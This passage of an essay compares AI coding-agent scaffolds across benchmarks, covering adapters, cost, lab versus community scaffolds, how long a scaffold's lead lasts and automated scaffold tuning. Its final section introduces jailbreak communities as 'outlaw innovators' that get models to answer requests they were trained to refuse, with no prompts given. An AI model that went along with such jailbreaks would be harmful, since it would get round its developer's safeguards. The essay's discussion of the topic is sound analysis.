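Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the adapter, the code that connects a scaffold to a test. Zheng and colleagues measured its effect using OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1. The agent solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one. (An earlier version of the study, which Liu and Han quote, gave 19.1% and 73.4%.) The minimal adapter required the model to write its changes in a strict format with exact line numbers, and 69.1% of the answers were too malformed for the grading software to apply. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the test software identified the changes.

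Neither the model nor the scaffold's main loop had improved, so the 52-point difference doesn't measure how good OpenClaw is. Comparing a scaffold whose adapter was written carefully with one whose adapter was written hastily could produce a gap that large, and readers of most published comparisons have no easy way to check whether this happened.

Time limits can have a similar effect. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of Terminal-Bench, found that OpenAI's models scored up to 29.9 points lower in Terminus-2, a scaffold from the benchmark's makers, than in Codex. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the models could do the same work in Terminus-2 but needed longer.

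Other large gaps come from a bad match between one model and one scaffold. The 39.2-point gap in Harness-Bench is between Qwen3.8-27B's scores of 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, the model made 69 calls to tools that Goose didn't have, 68 of them to a tool for reading files. In Goose, models are meant to read files from the command line, and other models did.

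Liu and Han traced another mismatch to the length limit on a single reply. With Qwen3.8-27B on their larger set, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. Of the 34 OpenCode attempts that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit recovered some of them, though not enough to be statistically significant. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks but less than 2 points ahead on the larger set.

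Such reversals can be large even between two community scaffolds. *ANCHOR* (2026) tested how well coding agents follow layered instructions. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-3.5-Flash scored 10.5 and 14.1 points higher in Cline. Testing only one of these models could therefore have made either scaffold look better.

The gap between the best and worst of seven scaffolds doesn't measure the difference a typical user would see, and it grows with the number of scaffolds tested. If all seven scaffolds in Harness-Bench were equally good, and outcomes on its 274 tasks varied as much from run to run as on Liu and Han's hard set, the best and worst of seven single runs would still be about 4 points apart on average. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of model and scaffold only once, so the smaller of their gaps, at around 5 points, may be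 mostly chance. But Nanobot, a lightweight scaffold, probably is weaker than the others, since it came last with six of the ten models.

The gains in Harness-Bench are smaller when measured against the median scaffold. For each of the ten models, including the Qwen model with the 39-point gap, the best of the seven scaffolds beat the median by 0.8 to 3.4 points. Yao and colleagues also chose a scaffold for each model using some of the tasks and tested the choice on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks done completely by about 2.6 points.

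By the same calculation, more of the scaffold effect remains in Claw-SWE-Bench, where the best scaffold beat the median by 4 to 6 points. The lowest scores all came from GenericAgent, a small scaffold designed to use few tokens, and most of the next lowest came from an automatically tuned version of it. The other five scaffolds' averages across the three models were within 5.6 points of one another. The three models' averages across all seven scaffolds differed by up to 23.6 points.

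Some large gains also come from tuning a scaffold on the test itself. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a program that rewrites a scaffold, tries it, and keeps what works. The program searched for improvements on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the resulting scaffold was scored on those same tasks, which the paper describes as standard practice for that test. A scaffold chosen this way will partly fit those particular tasks, and its score will overstate how well it does on others. This could inflate the scaffold's apparent contribution in any analysis of that leaderboard, including the one presented at ICML.

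Studies that find small effects are also biased, because many use tasks that the models can already do. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a perfect scaffold could have added only about 4 points. Inkling had more room to improve and showed a larger gap between scaffolds. In Harness-Bench, the models with higher scores varied less between scaffolds (a rank correlation of −0.76), but their scores of around 70 left plenty of room to improve, so saturation isn't the whole explanation. Stronger models may also cope better with an awkward scaffold, as they did with Goose's missing file reader.

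Short tasks also leave little room for a scaffold to make a difference. On LoopsBench, the set of long programming tasks described earlier, GPT-5.4 completed 15 of 112 in Codex and 5 in mini-SWE-agent. In a paired test, the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance is 4.1% if no task was solved in both scaffolds, and lower if some were. Unlike Codex, mini-SWE-agent never shortens a long conversation. In Liu and Han's experiment, Qwen3.8-27B ran out of context in mini-SWE-agent on 11 of the 45 hard tasks. The other scaffolds also failed most of those tasks, but the difference would probably matter more on longer work.

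These experiments suggest that switching between two well-made, properly connected scaffolds usually changes the score by a few points on programming tasks of ordinary length. Bigger gains come from fixing something that stops a particular model from working properly, or occur on tasks long enough to strain a simple loop.

### Cost

Scaffolds differ much more in what they cost to run. With GLM-5.3-Flash on Liu and Han's hard tasks, an attempt cost on average 1.81 yuan in Claude Code, 0.97 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.56 in OpenCode, and the order was the same in a rerun. Over the two runs, Claude Code solved 41 of 90 attempts and OpenCode 36, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 5.5, where an attempt cost 42 cents in Claude Code and 39 cents in each of the others.

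Liu and Han attribute the differences to the standing text that a scaffold sends with every call, the amount of history it keeps, and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's standing text is 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's is 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's is 800. Over 100 steps, that text alone adds up to 1.66 million tokens in Claude Code and 80,000 in mini-SWE-agent. Yet with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three because the model took 141 steps, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and each step lengthened the history.

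The bill also depends on what the model's provider charges for text it already processed in an earlier call. DeepSeek charges about 3% of the normal price for such text, and the vendor of GLM-5.3-Flash charges about 29%. Keeping a long history is therefore much cheaper with DeepSeek's model, but swapping the two price lists did not change the order of the scaffolds.

A more expensive scaffold doesn't reliably produce better results. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cost 95 cents a task in Nanobot and 32 cents in OpenClaw, but completed fewer tasks in full in Nanobot. Zheng and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 350 tasks in several scaffolds. It solved 250 in GenericAgent for a total of $12, 286 in Hermes for $36, and 266 in ZeroClaw for $99. A user with a fixed budget might sensibly choose GenericAgent, despite its low ranking, and rerun it on the tasks it failed.

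Vats and Golev report the largest difference, with OpenCode using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but this figure is doubtful. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's reported total averages about 13,500 tokens per task over 18 turns, or roughly 750 tokens a turn. A scaffold that sends its instructions and the whole conversation each turn would need far more, so Goose's counter probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev list differences in accounting among the likely causes. In Harness-Bench, OpenCode used about 2.3 times as many tokens as Goose with GPT-5.6 Sol, and slightly fewer than Goose with GLM-5.3.

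A scaffold's token use can grow during development without anyone noticing. Over the Qwen Code releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested, average token use per task rose by more than 70%, from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. The opening prompt had grown by about 8% and the number of turns by 18%, and these increases compounded because the scaffold resends everything on each turn. One release, which came out a day after the previous one, rewrote the search tools and changed how their output reached the model. It used 52% more tokens and solved the same share of tasks. The project's automatic tests had passed every change because they checked whether the code ran, not how many tokens the agent used.

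An outsider who makes a scaffold cheaper can let more people afford long runs, even if the benchmark score doesn't change. The overnight loop in the earlier example saves $500 of a developer's time and uses $300 of model calls. A scaffold that did the same work for a third of the cost would raise the gain from $200 to $400, and the loop would still be worth running if the lab doubled its price.

### Lab and community scaffolds on the same model

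A lab's scaffold should be most likely to beat outsiders' scaffolds when both run the lab's own model. The CORE-Bench team argues that labs have a systematic advantage because they can train a model to work well in their scaffold, which outsiders can't do. Liu and Han cite some evidence that such training could matter. Models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another.

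Several studies have directly compared scaffolds from labs and open communities. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 70 security tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested Codex, OpenHands, Pi and mini-SWE-agent on 58 chains of programming requests, in which each request builds on the code left by the previous one. The table shows these results alongside the others for Anthropic and OpenAI models.

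| Model | Test | Lab's scaffold | Community scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | CORE-Bench | Claude Code: almost 10 points lower | CORE-Agent: 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench, before grading fixes | Claude Code: 78% | CORE-Agent: 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Time horizon | Claude Code: ahead in 50.7% of samples | ReAct: ahead in the rest |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70 security tasks | Claude Code: 31 solved | OpenCode: 20 solved |
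| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, 45 hard tasks | Claude Code: 36, 37 and 36 solved | mini-SWE-agent: 37; OpenCode: 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, 391 other tasks | Claude Code: 95.1% | mini-SWE-agent: 93.1%; OpenCode: 93.4% |
| GPT-5 | Time horizon | Codex: ahead in 14.5% of samples | Triframe: ahead in the rest |
| GPT-5.4 | LoopsBench, 112 long tasks | Codex: 15 solved | mini-SWE-agent: 5 solved |
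| GPT-5.6 | 58 chains of requests | Codex: no higher | mini-SWE-agent: no lower |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Harness-Bench, 274 tasks | Codex: 69.8 | Five scaffolds: 66.5 to 73.1, median 71.2 |

The labs have the clearer wins. Claude Code alone solved 17 of the security tasks and OpenCode alone solved 6, a statistically significant difference, although OpenCode solved one more task than Claude Code in one of the Windows groups. Codex's lead on LoopsBench is also statistically significant in a paired test, and Claude Code's lead with Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench is the largest in the table. In the other rows, the two sides are close or the community is slightly ahead. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved a similar share of 266 tasks in Claude Code and OpenCode, but reread the same files much more often in OpenCode.

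The CORE-Bench result supports the idea that models are trained to do better in their own lab's scaffold less than it first appears to. CORE-Agent was a standard scaffold for comparing models, and its creators suspect that detailed instructions that had helped weaker models hindered a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 4, which predates the 4.5 models, also gained 14 points from moving to Claude Code, while Opus 4.1 lost almost 10. If Anthropic had trained its newer models to need Claude Code, METR should have seen a gain with Opus 4.5, and it didn't. For Opus 5.5, which is newer still, Liu and Han put Claude Code's lead at between 0 and 4 points. Any special training for Claude Code seems to carry over well to other scaffolds.

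Codex's results with OpenAI's own models are surprisingly ordinary. On Harness-Bench's general tasks, it ranked fifth or sixth of seven scaffolds with each of the three GPT-5.6 models, behind Claude Code every time. On the 26 tasks that involved images and other media, it ranked first with two of those models and second with the third, but that is too few tasks to show much. The gaps on the general tasks were only a few points and came from single runs, so they don't show that outsiders build better scaffolds for OpenAI's models than OpenAI does. But they make it unlikely that OpenAI has a large advantage on this kind of work.

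With models from other companies, community scaffolds do as well as lab scaffolds or better. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested OpenCode, Codex, Pi and LangChain's Deep Agents with Chinese models. OpenCode ranked first overall across three models and six sets of tasks, though the order changed with the model and the task. This is hardly a fair test of Codex, which OpenAI built for its own models. In a fairer test, on Claw-SWE-Bench, DeepSeek's scaffold ran the company's own DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and solved 76.5% of the tasks, fewer than the community scaffolds Hermes (81.7%), OpenClaw (79.8%) and Nanobot (79.6%) solved with the same model.

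These comparisons both support and weaken the case that outsiders set the pace. If mini-SWE-agent does about as well as Claude Code on ordinary repairs, neither Anthropic's scaffold nor any elaborate community scaffold adds much there. Performance depends mostly on the model, which only the labs and other companies that train models can improve. On Agents' Last Exam, a test that Liu and Han cite, scores differed by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

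Tests of this kind can also miss what outsiders do best. Researchers can only compare scaffolds on tasks that every scaffold can attempt, which excludes the new functions that users tend to create, according to user-innovation theory. OpenClaw scores much like any other scaffold on a set of software faults because the test doesn't require an agent to run all day or take instructions through WhatsApp.

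## How long a scaffold's advantage lasts

The experiments in the last section kept the model fixed. In practice, a better model arrives every few months, and it may do unaided what an older model could do only in a good scaffold. A scaffold's lead time is how long the older model in that scaffold outperforms newer models used without it. If lead times are two years, outsiders strongly influence what agents can do at any given moment, but if they are two months, outsiders only make the capabilities of the labs' next release available slightly earlier.

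### Measuring a scaffold in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad attempt to measure scaffolds and training on one scale. It examined fourteen ways of improving a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, agent scaffolds and further training on special data. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a quiz, so the paper converted each improvement into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

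The conversion starts with the scores of a model trained with compute *C*, with and without the scaffold. It then estimates *C*′, the compute needed to train a model that reaches the scaffolded score without the scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*. A gain of 5 means the scaffold raised that score as much as five times the training compute would have.

For agents, they estimate a gain equivalent to using more than ten times as much training compute. The estimate comes from LATS, a 2023 scaffold that has a model try several courses of action, test the resulting code, reflect on failures and continue from the most promising attempt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. OpenAI is thought to have used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, though it has not published the figure for either model.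 LATS also multiplied the cost of running the model by about 80.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, produced a gain of about 9 on two sets of maths problems. The prompt improved Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model more than scaling it to 540 billion parameters did.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers. They looked for cases where a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, so most of their figures are lower bounds. The chain-of-thought figure is probably too high. Google had trained the largest PaLM too little for its size, which made scale look less useful than it is, and newer models gained much less from chain of thought. The researchers behind the papers had also chosen their own tests, and may have preferred ones that suited their method.

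A second estimate for LATS, on a question-answering test, shows how unreliable such estimates can be. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points on that test, so Davidson and colleagues treated 15 points as equivalent to ten times the compute. LATS beat an earlier scaffold by 39 points, which is equivalent to 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. They call this estimate very uncertain because it extends a line drawn through two points.

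For many agents the gain is undefined, because a bare model cannot run a program or send a message however much compute its makers use, so no value of *C*′ exists. An always-on agent such as OpenClaw will always have this advantage over bare models, but it loses its advantage over a lab's products once the lab builds the same function into one. The workflow histories suggest that this usually takes between a few months and about a year.

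### Turning a gain into months

Where the gain *G* is meaningful, we can convert it into a lead time. Suppose the effective compute behind new models grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years, a new model has *g*^*t* times the effective compute of the old one, and it catches up with the old model in its scaffold when *g*^*t* equals *G*. The lead time in years is therefore log *G* / log *g*.

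| Compute-equivalent gain | Lead if compute grows 4x a year | Lead if it grows 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 14 months (1.2 years) | 8 months (0.65 years) |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 20 | 26 months | 14 months |

Because of the logarithms, a scaffold that is worth four times as much compute (20 instead of 5) lasts less than twice as long.

The two growth rates come from 2024 estimates by the research group Epoch AI. It found that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Its researchers also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given performance every 8 months, about a threefold improvement a year. New models benefit from both, so the better rate to use here is the product of four and three, a twelvefold gain a year. But the estimated halving time ranged from 5 to 14 months. Across both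 ranges, effective compute grows by a factor of 7 to 26 a year, and a fivefold gain lasts 6 to 10 months. These rates describe the years up to 2024, and a faster rate today would shorten every lead in the table.

The formula also assumes that the scaffold exists on the day the older model comes out, but usually someone has to build it first. LATS appeared in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4, so GPT-3.5 with LATS never had a lead over the newest plain model. If a scaffold would provide an eight-month lead but takes five months to build, three months of that lead remain.

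New models are also released at intervals, so a scaffold can keep its lead for longer than the formula predicts and then lose it in a day. The gain from a scaffold may change with the size of the model. If it does, a gain measured on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence of the gain on a 2026 model.

### Coding agents, 2024 to 2025

Coding scores provide a rough check that doesn't require estimating compute. On SWE-bench Verified in 2024, GPT-4o solved 23.2% of the problems with SWE-agent and 38.8% with Agentless, so the choice between these two academic scaffolds made a difference of 15.6 percentage points. SWE-agent lets the model choose its own steps, while Agentless has it follow a fixed sequence of finding the faulty code, writing several possible repairs and using tests to help pick one.

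Over the next year the models improved by more than that. A simple scaffold from Anthropic, with little more than a command line and a file editor, scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, a gain of 24.2 points in seven months, or about 3.5 points a month. At that pace, Agentless's advantage over SWE-agent would last four or five months. This roughly matches what happened with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. By October, a newer model in a plainer scaffold had passed GPT-4o's best result.

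Good scaffolds in the 2026 experiments typically differed by a few points, a lead that would have lasted about a month at the same pace. This calculation no longer works on SWE-bench Verified, because scores near 100% can't keep rising that fast.

### The race on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests offer a longer record, because outsiders and labs have competed on them since 2024. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first one. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for machines, but people can do it. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on that year's competition, at least two members of the public solved each task. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has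 to discover.

In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built a scaffold in which GPT-4o wrote thousands of short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The scaffold ran them on the example grids, had the model revise the most promising ones, and submitted answers from programs that fitted the examples. It scored 43% on puzzles the organisers had kept back, where GPT-4o alone managed about 5%. That lead lasted six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% that December. OpenAI had included ARC's public training puzzles in o3's training. It didn't release the model until the following April, so the scaffold's advantage lasted longer for people limited to released models.

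A year later, a scaffold's lead over plain models lasted only days. Poetiq, a start-up, built a scaffold that had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write, check and improve solutions to ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, confirmed a score of 54% in early December 2025, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. Within a week OpenAI released GPT-5.2, whose Pro version scored 54.2% with no outside scaffold and cost about half as much per puzzle. Poetiq then put GPT-5.2 into its scaffold and reported 75% on the public puzzles, so the scaffold was still useful with the next model.

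Entrants in ARC Prize's own competitions have to work offline with limited computing power, so they can't call a lab's hosted model. Instead they train small models, often adjusting them further on each puzzle's examples during the test. The winners scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024 and 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entries that year scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and that all the winning programs are open source. These are specialised systems rather than scaffolds around a frontier model. They show that outsiders can make fast progress on a narrow task without depending on a lab's service.

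### Who built the setup behind the 100% score

On ARC-AGI-3, the largest scaffold gains came first from a lab. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, the company looked at how the official scaffold ran it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew too long, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves.

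OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the reasoning from turn to turn, and the other summarized old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now publishes results for two setups: Standard, which carries forward only the notes a model saves, and Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for September's model. The November figures for the Standard setup come from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's reviews of the new models. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports the first perfect score.

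| Model | Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 79% | No result |

OpenAI built the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* and Willison, who calls it the company's custom harness. Its two functions are the ones OpenAI recommended in July. TNW also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best score in the standard setup at full effort.

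Whether such results should count is disputed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that a company didn't develop for the test and that every customer can use, as long as the settings and the cost are reported. He acknowledged that this makes comparisons between companies less equal. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% and Fable 5.2 scored 79%, but Fable leads on the standard setup, which is the only like-for-like comparison.

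Outsiders have matched the adapter. Strands Agents is an open-source agent framework from Amazon Web Services. Its developers ran Claude Opus 5 on 25 ARC-AGI-3 games and reported a score of 99.95%, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 in ARC Prize's standard setup. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the scaffold writes the current board to one file and the game's history to another. The model searches that history, writes small programs to test its ideas (734 across the 25 games), and saves its next moves in a third file for the scaffold to carry out.

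That comparison probably exaggerates the gain. The public set has 25 games, which developers can study while they write a scaffold, whereas the 30% is a leaderboard score on games that ARC Prize keeps private. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on the public games (13.3%) than on the others (7.8%). Even so, the choice of games is unlikely to explain a difference of almost 70 points.

On this test, some scaffolds keep their lead much longer than others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings on 29 July, and five weeks later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without them. But in November, Opus 5 in the Strands scaffold was still ahead of every newer model in the standard setup. The standard setup discards information that any long task needs, and a better model can only partly make up for that.

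### How labs absorb scaffolds

A lab can end a scaffold's advantage by training a model to do what the scaffold does. Chain of thought began in 2022 as a prompting technique that needed worked examples. By September 2024, OpenAI had trained its o1 model to reason at length without such a prompt, and most frontier models now do the same. The technique came from researchers at Google, so in this case one lab trained its model to use another lab's technique.

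In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the term internalisation for training scaffold functions into the model itself, and they include planning, tool use, checking and recovery from errors. *Harness-S* (2026) describes one method, in which a model that fails a task in its usual scaffold tries again in several altered versions of it, and training then uses what worked. The model kept its gains on three sets of tasks after it went back to the original scaffold, so it had absorbed part of what the altered scaffolds did for it.

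Labs also train models inside the scaffold they will sell. OpenAI says it trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, and runs them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex. This may explain much of the ARC-AGI-3 result, because the adapter restored Astra's training conditions. Outsiders whose scaffolds lack those conditions start at a disadvantage, but those who know about the conditions can remove it by changing two settings.

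This kind of training can tie a model to its scaffold. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four open models that other groups had trained for programming, two of them on records of agents working in OpenHands. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems that those two models solved before and after that training.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
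|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| The same, trained by Nebius | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| The same, trained as SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |

The Nebius model lost 29 points when it moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent, the drop that Liu and Han cite. SWE-Lego did worst in OpenCode, which could not read the format of SWE-Lego's tool requests.

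Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that the training caused these differences, because the untrained models' scores varied by fewer points. The case is weaker in proportional terms, since the untrained Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its score between OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, while the Nebius model lost 59%. Except for SWE-Lego in OpenCode, these trained models also beat their untrained versions in every scaffold tested, so much of what they learned carried over.

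*CoTrace* (2026), which developed a model and a scaffold together, reports a harsher result. In mini-SWE-agent, one stage of training cut the model's score on a set of software bugs from 34.7% to 24.7%, and about half of its attempts ended without any repair. The same model scored 35.0% in the scaffold developed with it. All these are fairly small open models. Frontier models seem to move between scaffolds much more easily, judging by how little Claude Opus 5.5's scores changed in Liu and Han's tests.

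In the last step of absorption, developers drop the parts of a scaffold that a model no longer needs. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with first showing that a better interface could raise a fixed model's score on fixing software bugs. SWE-agent gave the model special commands for searching, viewing and editing files. The SWE-agent team later released mini-SWE-agent, which has none of those commands and, with newer models, scores far higher than SWE-agent did in 2024. Function calling likewise removed the need to extract actions from a model's prose. Such a scaffold is now a short loop that anybody can write, and the advantage has moved to whoever trained the model.

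### Whether new models make room for new scaffolds

Better models may also give scaffolds new uses. Davidson and colleagues noted that larger models often gain more from an enhancement than smaller ones. Chain of thought helped large models most, and smaller versions of the Toolformer model struggled to learn to use tools. Loops like Auto-GPT's likewise became useful only with later models. On this view, labs absorb old scaffolds while outsiders find uses for abilities new to the latest model.

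Most of the 2026 measurements on fixed sets of tasks show the opposite, with the gain shrinking as models improve. *Harness^2* (2026) reports on a scaffold that a program had refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash. On coding tasks, the unchanged scaffold added 17.3 points for GLM-5, 2.6 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and 0.3 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the successor to 3.5 Flash. On office tasks, however, it still added 6.4 points for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

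*MemoHarness* (2026) fits the pattern less well. A scaffold found with one OpenAI model raised GLM-5's score on command-line tasks from 0.500 to 0.733, but raised GPT-4.1's only from 0.500 to 0.538. *MemoHarness* suggests that a strong starting point leaves less room for improvement, but that can't explain the difference here because both models started at the same score.

The two views are compatible if the tasks change. As models improve, a scaffold adds less on any given task, but harder tasks become possible and the simple loop struggles again, as it did with GPT-5.4 on the long programming tasks in LoopsBench. Outsiders would then hold a series of short leads on different tasks. However, leads don't necessarily shrink with every new model. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 was among the strongest models available and gained more from its scaffold than any model in the older tests.

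### Models that write scaffolds

Until recently, people had to tune a scaffold by hand after each new model came out. In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 do the tuning. They started with a scaffold whose only tool was a command line and ran it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2. One copy of the model then read the records and wrote reports on why attempts had failed. Another copy edited the scaffold and wrote down which tasks each edit should fix and which it might break. The next round tested those predictions, and the program reversed edits that had not worked. The editing copy could not change the grading software, switch models or raise the reasoning budget.

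After ten rounds and about 32 hours, the score had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex running the same model. Most of the improvement came from new tools, stored memory and code that steps in between the model's actions. The rewritten instructions on their own lowered the score.

As with Meta-Harness, part of the gain may be specific to the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks used to develop the new scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in development, the new scaffold solved 75.6% of the 500 problems and the original solved 75.2%, a difference of two problems, although the new one used 12% fewer tokens. It also raised the scores of models from three other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but on the same Terminal-Bench tasks.

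*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guards against this by scoring the finished scaffold on separate tasks. It gave nine models up to 48 hours each to improve a scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Flash using 160 practice tasks, then tested the results on 448 others. The original scaffold scored 29.7. The best automatic one, by GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.3, and a combination of three scaffolds that people had built for the different kinds of task scored 47.5.

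About four fifths of the improvement came from web research, where GPT-5.6 Sol added 32.8 points by writing the search and page-reading tools that the original lacked. Scores rose by 11 points on general tasks and only 3.2 on office work. Huang and colleagues say that the models beat human designers on general tasks, but the scores were 59.4% and 56.3% on 64 tasks, a difference of two tasks in a single run. They had also picked tasks where the quality of the scaffold affects the score, so gains on ordinary work would probably be smaller.

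The results include a direct comparison between weaker models with a good scaffold and stronger models without one. In these runs, GLM-5.2 improved a separate scaffold for each agent model.

| Model inside the agent | Original scaffold | Improved scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 43.5 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 48.4 | 10.4 |

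With an improved scaffold, the Qwen model matched plain DeepSeek, and DeepSeek beat plain GLM-5.2. On these tasks, improving the scaffold helped about as much as moving up to the next stronger model. Stronger models again gained less, and a bad edit could do a lot of harm. When Qwen3.7-Max edited the scaffold for GLM-5.2, the score on general tasks dropped from 73.4 to 46.9.

Automation shortens the time outsiders need to write a scaffold, so they keep more of its lead. If a scaffold has an eight-month lead and takes 32 hours to write instead of five months, nearly the whole lead remains. Automation is also cheap. GPT-5.6 Sol's run cost more than $500, but GLM-5.2 achieved most of the same improvement for under $40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro added 9.4 points for less than a dollar. Those prices cover only the model doing the improving, not the agent's own attempts at the practice tasks, which can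 number up to 4,480 in a full run. Outsiders can do this work, since universities and smaller companies developed both of these systems.

Labs have the stronger position for general-purpose scaffolds. They can run the same search before releasing a model, without paying retail prices for tokens, and release the model with a tuned scaffold. They can then train on the successful attempts, which outsiders can do only with open-weight models. An outsider would have to improve on the lab's tuned scaffold and compete with everyone else who ran a similar search that week.

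The small gains on office tasks suggest that outsiders may keep an advantage in such work. Huang and colleagues think the models had trouble discovering specialised workflows, though even the human-built scaffold beat the original by only 5.5 points on these tasks. An automatic search needs practice tasks and a way to grade them. Public tests supply both for coding, but for a firm's monthly accounts they have to come from someone who knows the work, and that knowledge is what von Hippel calls "sticky", or hard to transfer.

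## Jailbreak communities as unwanted innovators

Labs willingly adopted some of what their users invented, such as plan mode, but they try to prevent jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. People have shared jailbreaks online since OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of these people are outsiders, and they often work fast, so they could be setting the pace in a way the labs don't want. Whether they are depends on whether a jailbreak makes a model more capable or only less likely to refuse.

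### Outlaws before AI

*Harnessing the Hackers* (Flowers, 2006; journal version 2008) introduced the term "outlaw innovation" for user innovation that the producer opposes, often because it breaks the law or the producer's terms. Some outlaw users are also lead users. Companies seek out lead users to learn from them, but outlaw users often hide because the company may sue.

One of Flowers's cases is Aibo, a robot dog that Sony released in 1999. An anonymous programmer published software that gave it new abilities, such as dancing to music. In 2001 Sony demanded that he remove some of the files, but backed down after owners protested. Sony later released a free set of programming tools very similar to his.

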